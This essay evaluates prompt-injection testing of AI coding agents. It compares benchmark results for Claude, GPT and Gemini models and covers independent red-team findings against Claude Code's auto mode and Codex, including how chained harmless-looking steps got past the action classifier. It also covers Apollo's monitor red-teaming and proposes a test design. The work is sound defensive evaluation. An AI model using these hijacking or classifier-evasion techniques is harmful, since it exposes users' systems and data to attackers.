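The single-attempt rates are 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for Sol. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once against each model, that is 2, 6 and 35 successes. The difference between 2 and 6 could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's other tests show an improvement. The difference between 2 and 35 is much too large to be chance on these attacks.

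However, several of the 35 successes may come from the same scenario. Sol's rate after 15 attempts implies that attacks succeeded against it in at least six of the 28 scenarios, so the evidence that Sol would also do worse on other tasks comes from roughly six scenarios.

Anthropic writes that Sol was 10 times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked within 15 attempts. This multiple is uncertain because so few attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. For a single attempt, the counts above give a multiple of about 17, and one more success against Opus 5 would have reduced it to about 12. The ranking of the two models is more certain, because Sol's attack success rate after one attempt is higher than Opus 5's after 15. Opus 5 therefore did better at every number of attempts up to 15.

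### Conditions that would make the gap too small

Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards but tested its rivals' models through public endpoints that may have had safeguards such as filters. This is a real possibility, because Gray Swan had to ask some developers to turn off such filters for its first competition. Any filter left on would have lowered the rivals' attack success rates, so the gap between the models without safeguards would be wider than the table shows.

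The source of the attacks may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. Sonnet 4.6 was a target in the competition, and attacks that beat it might also work on closely related models. In the first competition, attacks that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time against Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time. The similarity between the two Claude models could explain the difference, but so could Sonnet 4.5's strong resistance, since attacks that beat resistant models tend to transfer well. Anthropic doesn't list all the targets in the newer competition, so the attacks may also include some that beat older GPT models.

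### Conditions that would make the gap too large

Training on competition data could have helped Claude. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and held back the rest. Under that rule, Anthropic would have received 1,294 of the 2,679 attacks in the first benchmark, and OpenAI 1,229. But only Anthropic would have received the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, which were also the ones that worked best on other developers' models.

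It is unclear whether the same rule applied to the newer competition, or whether Anthropic trained on any of the 1,130 attacks in its table. Anthropic states that the environments in its browser test never appear in training, but it doesn't say this about the benchmark. If Opus 5 was trained on similar attacks, its 2.0% attack success rate would understate how often unfamiliar ones succeed.

A fixed set of attacks could also overstate the robustness of models from whichever developer has trained hardest against well-known tricks. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding test succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios without safeguards, but Anthropic gives no results for rival models in that test. They might have done much worse than Opus 5, or the gap might have been smaller than on the fixed attacks.

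Finally, Anthropic chose which benchmark to publish. It retired an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models were close to a perfect score. This was reasonable and didn't obviously favour Claude, since Anthropic wanted a test that would be harder for its models. But developers in general have more reason to publish comparisons they win than ones they lose, and readers can't know how many comparisons were left out.

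Google's choice of comparison models deserves attention as well as Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon*, on the blog thezvi, that Google's safety report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins. His clearest example concerns flattery of users rather than prompt injection, but readers should still ask why any such table includes the models it does.

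Differences in reasoning settings could widen or narrow the gap between models. Every model in Anthropic's table reasoned before acting, but the card doesn't specify how much, and one developer's "high" setting may not match another's. Reasoning helped Kimi K2, against which 35% of Gray Swan's transferred attacks succeeded without it and 30% with it. It seems to have hurt Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's browser test, where attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time without reasoning and 31.5% with it.

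### Whether other tests agree

Nobody has measured how large most of these biases are, so a reader can't correct the table for them. It is more useful to check whether the gap also appears in a test with different weaknesses.

The card for Sonnet 5 reports a week-long contest that Anthropic and Gray Swan held, in which experienced attackers competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios. The attackers didn't know which model they faced, but they could adapt to its responses. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. The Claude models again ran without safeguards, while the others ran in their normal configuration.

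This result makes it unlikely that training on old attack texts explains the whole gap, because people wrote new attacks for each model. GPT-5.5's rate was about 16 times Claude's, a wider gap than on the fixed benchmark. However, the contest has the same organisers as the benchmark, and its results appear in the same developer's documents. The contest also didn't include Opus 5. Anthropic was still preparing an equivalent one for that model when it published the model's card.

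OpenAI's own test ranks its three models in the reverse order of Anthropic's table. TechRepublic reports attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna in OpenAI's test. In Anthropic's table, Sol is the most resistant of the three and Luna is by far the least. OpenAI tested the models with GPT-Red, an attacker it had also used to train them, so all three may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack about equally well. If OpenAI ran GPT-Red against Claude and published the results, that table would probably favour OpenAI, because Anthropic couldn't have trained Claude against GPT-Red.

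Anthropic's table also raises doubt about how far Sol's training against GPT-Red generalised. On Gray Swan's attacks, Sol's rate was 20.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%. A filter on GPT-5.5's endpoint could have hidden some improvement, but the simpler explanation is that much of what Sol learned was specific to GPT-Red.

### What happens when the leaders get close to zero

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so well that their results no longer separate them. Agent Red Teaming saturated quickly. In November 2025, when Opus 4.5 was well ahead of its rivals on a Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had reported the lowest rate yet for Mythos 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and the company soon stopped using Agent Red Teaming.

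Attacks from the first competition have likewise become less effective over time. Fewer than 1% of them work on recent Gemini models, and none worked on GPT-5.6. But the newer attacks in Anthropic's table succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on the first attempt, so Sol was still vulnerable to human attackers.

The newer benchmark is already close to saturation for the best-scoring models. Suppose that attacks succeed against one model 0.1% of the time and against another 0.3% of the time. In 1,130 attacks, we would expect only about one success against the first model and three against the second. Even if the attacks are independent, the more vulnerable model will score as well as the other or better about one time in five. Attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance of a misleading result is higher.

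Even if no attack succeeded in any of the 28 scenarios, the same attacks might still succeed in up to about 10% of similar scenarios.

Gemini 4 Argon's score is now in this saturated range. Gray Swan's tracker lists an attack success rate within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Argon and 2.0% for Opus 5. Neither figure shows how the model would do against a stronger attacker, such as the copy of Argon that broke Argon in 34% of scenarios. The benchmark can still separate weaker models, such as Sol and Luna.

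Dziemian announced plans for new competitions every quarter, with fresh scenarios and current models. These should separate the leading models again, but each new set of attacks also makes older results harder to use. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's table but 27.0% in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which used a different selection of Gray Swan's attacks. Astra's 8.5% comes from that second selection, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates in Anthropic's table. Scaling it by the ratio of Sol's two rates gives about 6.3%, but that assumes the change of attacks affected both models equally. A developer that adopts a new set should rerun its older models and its rivals' on it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

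### Using the table to choose a model

Anthropic's table is most useful to a company that plans to call a model through its API, because the test used the rivals' models roughly as such a company would receive them. The results give it good reason to consider Opus 5 more resistant than Sol, and much more resistant than Luna. Only a very large bias would reverse either gap, and the contest with live attackers suggests that Claude models really were more resistant than OpenAI's in general at the time.

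The ranking may not hold on other surfaces. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but far worse in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, at 29.7% compared with 0.93%. A company that used the cross-developer table to choose a model for a browser agent could easily have picked the wrong one. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tied at 0.19% in the live contest, but Opus 4.8 did better in tool use, where no attack succeeded against it, and Sonnet 5 did better in coding.

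The 2.0% for Opus 5 applies to an attacker who tries 15 texts that had already worked on other models, in a scenario designed to give those texts a chance of working. It isn't an estimate of how often attackers will compromise customers' agents.

The table is even less useful to a buyer comparing finished agents, because it omits the safeguards in Anthropic's products and perhaps most of those in its rivals' products. Comparing Claude Cowork with a competitor's agent would require testing both products as customers receive them, against attackers who can adapt to each.

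## What independent testing adds

In July 2026, an outside firm called Trajectory Labs attacked two finished coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None of its attacks succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. In August, an outside researcher working alone hijacked Claude Code in auto mode in most of his attempts. Both results are probably accurate, but reconciling them requires knowing who chose the attacks and why.

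### What "independent" can mean

How independent a test is depends on who paid for it, who picked the targets and attacks, what access the tester had, who decided what to publish, and whether the developer had already seen the attacks. A test can be independent in some respects and not others. Anthropic had not seen Trajectory Labs' scenarios, but it commissioned the test and announced the results itself.

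The table shows the usual arrangements for five kinds of tester, though individual contracts vary.

| Tester | Who pays | Who picks targets and attacks | Access | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned firm | The developer | The developer picks the targets; the firm may write the attacks | Whatever the contract allows | Often the developer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute | Public versions, or early ones by agreement | The institute, within any agreement |
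| Public competition | Sponsors, often including developers | The organiser picks the targets; participants write the attacks | Models with filters off, if developers agree | The organiser |
| Security vendor | The vendor | The vendor | Public versions | The vendor |
| Uninvited researcher | The researcher or an employer | The researcher | Public versions | The researcher |

Any of these testers can use attacks that the developer hasn't seen, but only until the developer receives them and can train against them.

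Each tester also has something to gain. A commissioned firm wants more work, and clients may prefer firms whose tests they pass. A government institute depends on developers' goodwill for early access to models, though it has nothing to sell. A competition organiser wants attention, and one organiser, Gray Swan, also sells security products.

Security vendors benefit when agents look unsafe, and uninvited researchers build their reputations by breaking into systems. A single working attack is enough to make news, but few people would read about one that failed. TechRadar's *'Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this'* reports that Mozilla's 0din security team got Claude Code to give an outsider control of a developer's computer.

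Who controls publication probably matters more than who pays for the test. A firm's good results are believable, even if the developer paid for them, when the developer couldn't have stopped the firm from publishing bad ones. A developer that controls publication can commission several tests and announce only the best result. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a reader who sees only one good result can't rule it out.

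### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios 10 times each against each agent, or 720 runs per agent. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

Trajectory Labs also ran both products with their permission checks off. The counts in the table follow from the percentages that Anthropic published.

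| Agent | Permission checks | Successful runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Off | About 2 of 2,160 in total | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The total of 2,160 assumes that the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models as the first row.

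The comparison is stronger because both products faced the same scenarios, used the same browser connection and ran in their latest public versions. Sol also used its highest reasoning setting, "max", while the Claude models used "high", so Anthropic didn't disadvantage its rival by limiting Sol's reasoning.

The test's most convincing result is that, with permission checks off, attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against Sol as against Claude. Chance can't explain a gap that large on these scenarios, and Claude also did much better than Sol in Anthropic's earlier tables of Gray Swan attacks.

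However, the test used attacks transferred from Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. Anthropic says this treats the models equally, because all of them faced unfamiliar attacks. That is fair for comparing the models, but it means nobody looked for weaknesses peculiar to Opus 5 or revised an attack after auto mode blocked it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Opus 4.7 was running in auto mode while the attacks were being developed. If it wasn't, the attacks had not been tested during development against the classifier that checks an agent's actions.

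As with Anthropic's Gray Swan table, it is hard to tell which developer benefited from the source of the attacks. Other Claude models may share Opus 4.7's weaknesses, but Anthropic may have fixed many of them while training later models.

The zero is also less precise than it looks, because the 720 runs cover only 72 scenarios. By the rule of three, it is compatible with the same attacks succeeding at least once in 10 runs in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. A tester would need about 300 scenarios without a success to lower this limit to 1%.

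The announcement presents the result as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, but this test could hardly have shown that because the attacks almost never worked even without auto mode. About two attacks succeeded in 2,160 runs with checks off, and none succeeded in 2,160 runs with auto mode on. If auto mode made no difference, both successes would fall in the runs without it about one time in four. To measure what a safeguard adds, a tester needs attacks that often get past the model on its own.

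The test is more informative about OpenAI's safeguard. Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, a reduction of about 69%. But the 42 successes could have come from as few as 5 of the 72 scenarios or as many as 42, so a customer can't tell whether Codex has a few serious weaknesses or many small ones. The results may also be out of date, because Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and Anthropic acknowledged in its 7 August announcement that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

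Neither result covers the two companies' browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs built its own connection to Chrome without the safeguards in those extensions. Anthropic therefore advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a customer might have. The choice of connection probably affected the results, because OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that required working from browser screenshots. A company that uses Codex only for text-based coding should give less weight to the 5.83% figure.

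### Better evidence of what auto mode adds

The same announcement includes a more useful test of auto mode, although not of prompt injection. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 13.6% of them rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

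This is good evidence that auto mode beats asking people to approve every action. People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after more than 50 requests. They may have been less careful than with their own code, but the gap between them and auto mode is probably too large for greater care to close.

Willison (2026) pointed out the next day, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that the 89% also means auto mode allowed 11% of the commands. He accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the zero for prompt injection. He worried most about an attack that looks like a routine part of setting up a project, because he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

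### What uninvited researchers found

The first attack of this kind that drew wide attention came less than three weeks later. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, tested the 0% result with an attack aimed at the product. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main attack succeeded in 3 of 5 runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in 3 of 5 and 4 of 5.

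*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, by a second researcher, veganmosfet, reports a different attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. In both researchers' attacks, a routine user request led the agent through a series of reasonable-looking steps that ended with it running the attacker's code.

| Attack on Opus 5 in auto mode | Successful runs | 95% confidence interval |
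|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, main attack | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, second attack, first version | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, second attack, second version | 4 of 5 | 28% to over 99% |
| veganmosfet | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals are wide because the samples are tiny, as Rehberger acknowledges, but even the lowest figure in the table is far above zero. The difference between a 15% and a 95% success rate matters to anyone who runs an agent on untrusted material, but either rate is high enough to be useful to a criminal.

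The intervals account only for chance variation when the same attack is repeated. They don't show how the agent would handle other attacks, because each researcher chose an attack that worked. A researcher might try 50 ideas, abandon 49 and publish one that succeeds in 4 runs out of 5. The 80% would be accurate for the published attack, but it would be almost no evidence of how well the average idea works. So Rehberger's and veganmosfet's rates shouldn't go in a table beside a developer's average over many scenarios.

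Failed attacks that do get published are therefore especially useful. After attacking several Claude models, veganmosfet calls Opus 5 with auto mode the hardest prompt injection target yet. Veganmosfet had good reason to stress how easily the agent was compromised, so this is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's defences have improved. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that an earlier attack on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 4 of 10 runs, and that it was difficult to write an attack that didn't set off the model's safety classifiers.

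The 6 in 10 result also gives a rough idea of how much protection auto mode adds, which the Trajectory Labs test couldn't show. Opus 5 tried to run the attacker's code in all 10 runs, and auto mode's classifier stopped it in 4, a block rate of 40% for this attack, with an interval from 12% to 74%. The classifier was also inconsistent. It rates each action for severity and blocks anything above 50. It rated the dangerous action 78 in one blocked run, but rated an action with much the same effect 15 in a run it allowed.

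Auto mode could make a successful attack worse. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode denied the command. An attack success rate counts these runs the same as runs in which Claude detected nothing, so it doesn't measure how well a product recovers.

### How both results can be true

Trajectory Labs' 0% is the average success rate over 72 scenarios, while Rehberger's 60% to 80% is the rate within one scenario he designed. If 1% of the situations Claude Code encounters were as vulnerable as Rehberger's, a random set of 72 would include none of them about 48% of the time. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the 0%. But the 0% is little reassurance against an attacker who has found such a situation, because attackers don't choose situations at random.

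The researchers could also design their attacks specifically for auto mode, and the tests of twelve published defences described earlier showed how much difference that can make.

Rehberger's attack may not count as prompt injection. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that an ordinary action became harmful. A scanner looking for planted instructions would have found none, and a test limited to such instructions would omit this kind of attack, even though the user is harmed either way. In veganmosfet's attack, by contrast, hints from the attacker steered the agent at several points, which is much closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection.

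The product version may also have mattered, since Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and veganmosfet tested 2.1.228. But an attack published before the Trajectory Labs test also worked on one of the same models. On 8 July, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack on Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review that used instructions scattered through a software library's source code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack worked on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. No attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded in Trajectory Labs' 720 runs later that month.

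AI Now, a research institute, used its attack to warn against relying on such agents for security work, so it had an interest in the attack succeeding. It showed that an attack was possible but, like the other uninvited researchers, had no reason to pick a typical one. Still, the same attack worked on both companies' products, so a buyer couldn't have removed the risk by switching between Claude Code and Codex.

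Outsiders also notice product features that tests of named models can miss. In July, veganmosfet (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8* that Claude Code automatically switched from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked a request. A customer who chose Fable 5 for its low attack success rate could therefore end up relying on Opus 4.8's resistance to prompt injection instead.

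### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it didn't treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that the company told him the behaviour was working as designed. In Crosley's fuller summary of Rehberger's account, Anthropic describes auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, which it doesn't expect to catch a determined attack made up of harmless-looking steps. On this view, the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with control over what the agent can reach on the network.

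This is sound advice, and Rehberger and Willison recommend much the same. But it doesn't fit well with how Anthropic had promoted the 0% figure. Willison quotes a member of the Claude Code team who suggested that the August announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Rehberger calls Anthropic's two positions mixed messages. Crosley thinks the positions are compatible, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the 0% as a property of the product.

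Crosley is right that both statements can be true, but a customer who saw only the zero would have had little reason to isolate the agent. Anthropic's announcement does warn that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. The warning comes near the end of a long article, well after the zero.

Isolation also has drawbacks. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An isolated agent also usually needs some network access, and something has to screen that traffic. A buyer should therefore treat auto mode as a way to reduce the number of successful attacks and isolation as a way to limit the damage from those that still succeed.

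Anthropic changed auto mode soon afterwards. Claude Code 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped automatically approving some attempts to get around network controls or obtain cloud credentials, and began asking for permission before the agent first reads files outside its working folders. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack, so a retest would be needed to establish whether they would have.

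### Uninvited tests with many cases

Outsiders can test a public product systematically without a contract from its developer, as academic researchers did in July 2026 with IssueTrojanBench. Vaughan (2026) describes 4,176 runs against Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, in which the attacker hid a malicious request in an issue, the written description of a bug or task that a coding agent receives. In 66.5% of the runs, the attack got past every guardrail.

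That rate is far above Trajectory Labs' zero, but an agent has more reason to follow instructions in an issue than in a web page, because the user has asked it to deal with the issue. The researchers' rate also combines three products, so it isn't a rate for Claude Code. It is mainly useful for showing that results from web pages and tool outputs may not carry over to a task description written by a stranger. A company that lets the public file issues and has an agent work on them should ask for a test of that setup.

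According to Vaughan, the main defence in these runs was the model's own refusal rather than the software around it. Trajectory Labs' results for Claude fit this, since almost no attacks succeeded even with permission checks off. Its Codex results do not fit, because Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that had got past the model.

Another outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's authority were not. The classifier missed a far higher share of unauthorised actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits. A higher rate was to be expected, since Anthropic's figure came from real use and the study used deliberately ambiguous cases. The study also involved no attacker. Customers can still act on the finding that file edits went unchecked.

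### What repeated testing adds

A single test, even an independent one, can't show whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only the examples it received. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a two-week pilot on auto mode designed to distinguish a general fix from a fix for specific examples.

Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's classifier would block them. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen.

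The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve it. If the original classifier had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the improved one would miss about 7.8% of them (half of the original 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%).

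The improvement on unseen attacks is the most valuable result, because it suggests that Anthropic fixed more than the example attacks. The 2% also matters, because a tester who reran only the attacks that had succeeded would have missed the losses.

Apollo put harmful actions into existing sessions, so it tested whether the classifier would stop an agent that was already misbehaving, whatever the cause. A real prompt injection would have to fool the model first, so neither the 12% nor the 7% is an attack success rate for prompt injection. Anthropic adds that the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points, so the 7% isn't an estimate of what it misses in normal use.

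Apollo Research's own account of the pilot, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no rates, so the rates cited here come from Anthropic. It does describe a difficulty with the fix. A classifier needs enough context to judge an action, but more information makes it slower and more expensive, and exposes it to injection. A retest should therefore include attacks on the classifier as well as the agent.

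Apollo sensibly plans to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version of its monitoring software or when models become riskier. Apollo also sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents, so it gains if companies believe that agents need monitoring. This gives it no obvious reason to prefer a high or a low rate for Anthropic.

### What governments have published

Government institutes are well placed to run comparative tests because they don't sell agents and can sometimes get access that the public can't. So far, their most useful published work on agent hijacking has been about methods.

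In an early example of independent testing, CAISI, the American institute, and testers from its British counterpart attacked an agent running a 2024 version of Claude. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best of their new attacks 81%. These figures are too old to describe any current product, but the gap between them is a good argument for having somebody other than the developer write the attacks.

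The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, hosted on the British government's evaluation site, tests coding agents as they work on software inside a sealed container with fake secrets planted as bait. Of its 45 cases, 35 contain an injection and 10 are harmless. The scoring also records whether an agent that resisted an attack told the user about it. No model raised a false alarm in any run, but with only 10 harmless cases, the true false alarm rate on similar cases could be as high as about 26%.

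Anyone can run CodeIPI, so it helps a company check its own agent cheaply. It has the usual weaknesses of a static public benchmark, and the most complete published analysis covers GPT-4o mini, an old model.

The outside evaluators and auditors that AI developers promised in September 2026 could add a lot, depending on their terms. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety procedures could approve the company without running any injections. An evaluator who works inside the company and may publish freely could report results with safeguards off and any tests the company chose not to announce. Customers should ask whether the contract covers prompt injection rather than assume that "safety" includes it.

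### A specification for a useful test

A better test of Claude Code and Codex would use the same scenarios for both products, covering web pages, files, tool results and issues written by strangers. It would include attacks like Rehberger's that arrange the agent's environment without planting an instruction. The tester would run every scenario with the safeguards off and again with the product's default settings, and record the exact versions. For models that run on a company's own servers, the developer would have to confirm that no hidden filter was running.

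Each system would face an attacker that adapts to it, both with safeguards on and with them off. The attacker should start afresh on each system, with the same model, feedback and maximum number of attempts. The attacking model should be one that neither developer has trained against, which would rule out OpenAI's GPT-Red. Human attackers should also take part, with the same number of paid hours on each product.

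The tester would publish the success rate at every number of attempts up to the maximum, along with the results for each scenario. It would also report how many of the user's tasks each agent finished, with and without an attack. Before starting, the tester and any sponsor should agree in writing that the results will be published whatever they are. The tester would keep the attacks and scenarios hidden from all the developers until publication.

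The tester should hold back some scenarios until a major update to the model or its safeguards, then run new attacks on them and repeat a sample of the old attacks to look for losses like the 2% in Apollo's pilot. It can't do this for every release, because Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.205 to 2.1.259 between mid-July and early September 2026. A small retest after each change to the classifier and a full one two or three times a year would be more realistic.

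The full test would be expensive, but a large developer could afford it. With 300 scenarios, up to 100 attempts in each, and two products tested with and without safeguards, the maximum is 120,000 attempts. If each attempt cost $1, computing would cost at most $120,000, plus the human attackers' pay. The actual number of attempts would be lower, because the tester can stop at the first success in a scenario and still draw the whole curve. A tester with less money should reduce the attempts per scenario before reducing the number of scenarios, as long as the attacker still has enough attempts to adapt.

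Few researchers could pay for this kind of testing alone, and a developer that does will seem to have bought the result. Several developers or large customers could share the cost and let a government institute choose the tester. This would also stop any one sponsor from choosing which rivals to include. Developers who expect to do badly might refuse to join, but the tester could still attack their public products, as Trajectory Labs did with Codex, and report that it couldn't confirm which safeguards were on.

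Publishing working attacks would help other researchers check the results, but it would also help criminals, and developers could train against the published texts without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester can instead publish the rates, the scenarios it no longer uses and a general description of each technique, and give the working texts only to the affected developers. If an attack works on several products, as AI Now's did, the tester should send it to all the affected developers at the same time and set a fixed date for releasing further details.

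Other researchers would then have to take some of the results on trust. A second tester, bound by the same rules, could check those results by rerunning a random sample of the attacks. Rehberger partly solved this problem for his own attack. He published a detailed account but hid part of the website's address, and made the site show the malicious content only to computers he had approved, so that he could reuse the attack in future tests.
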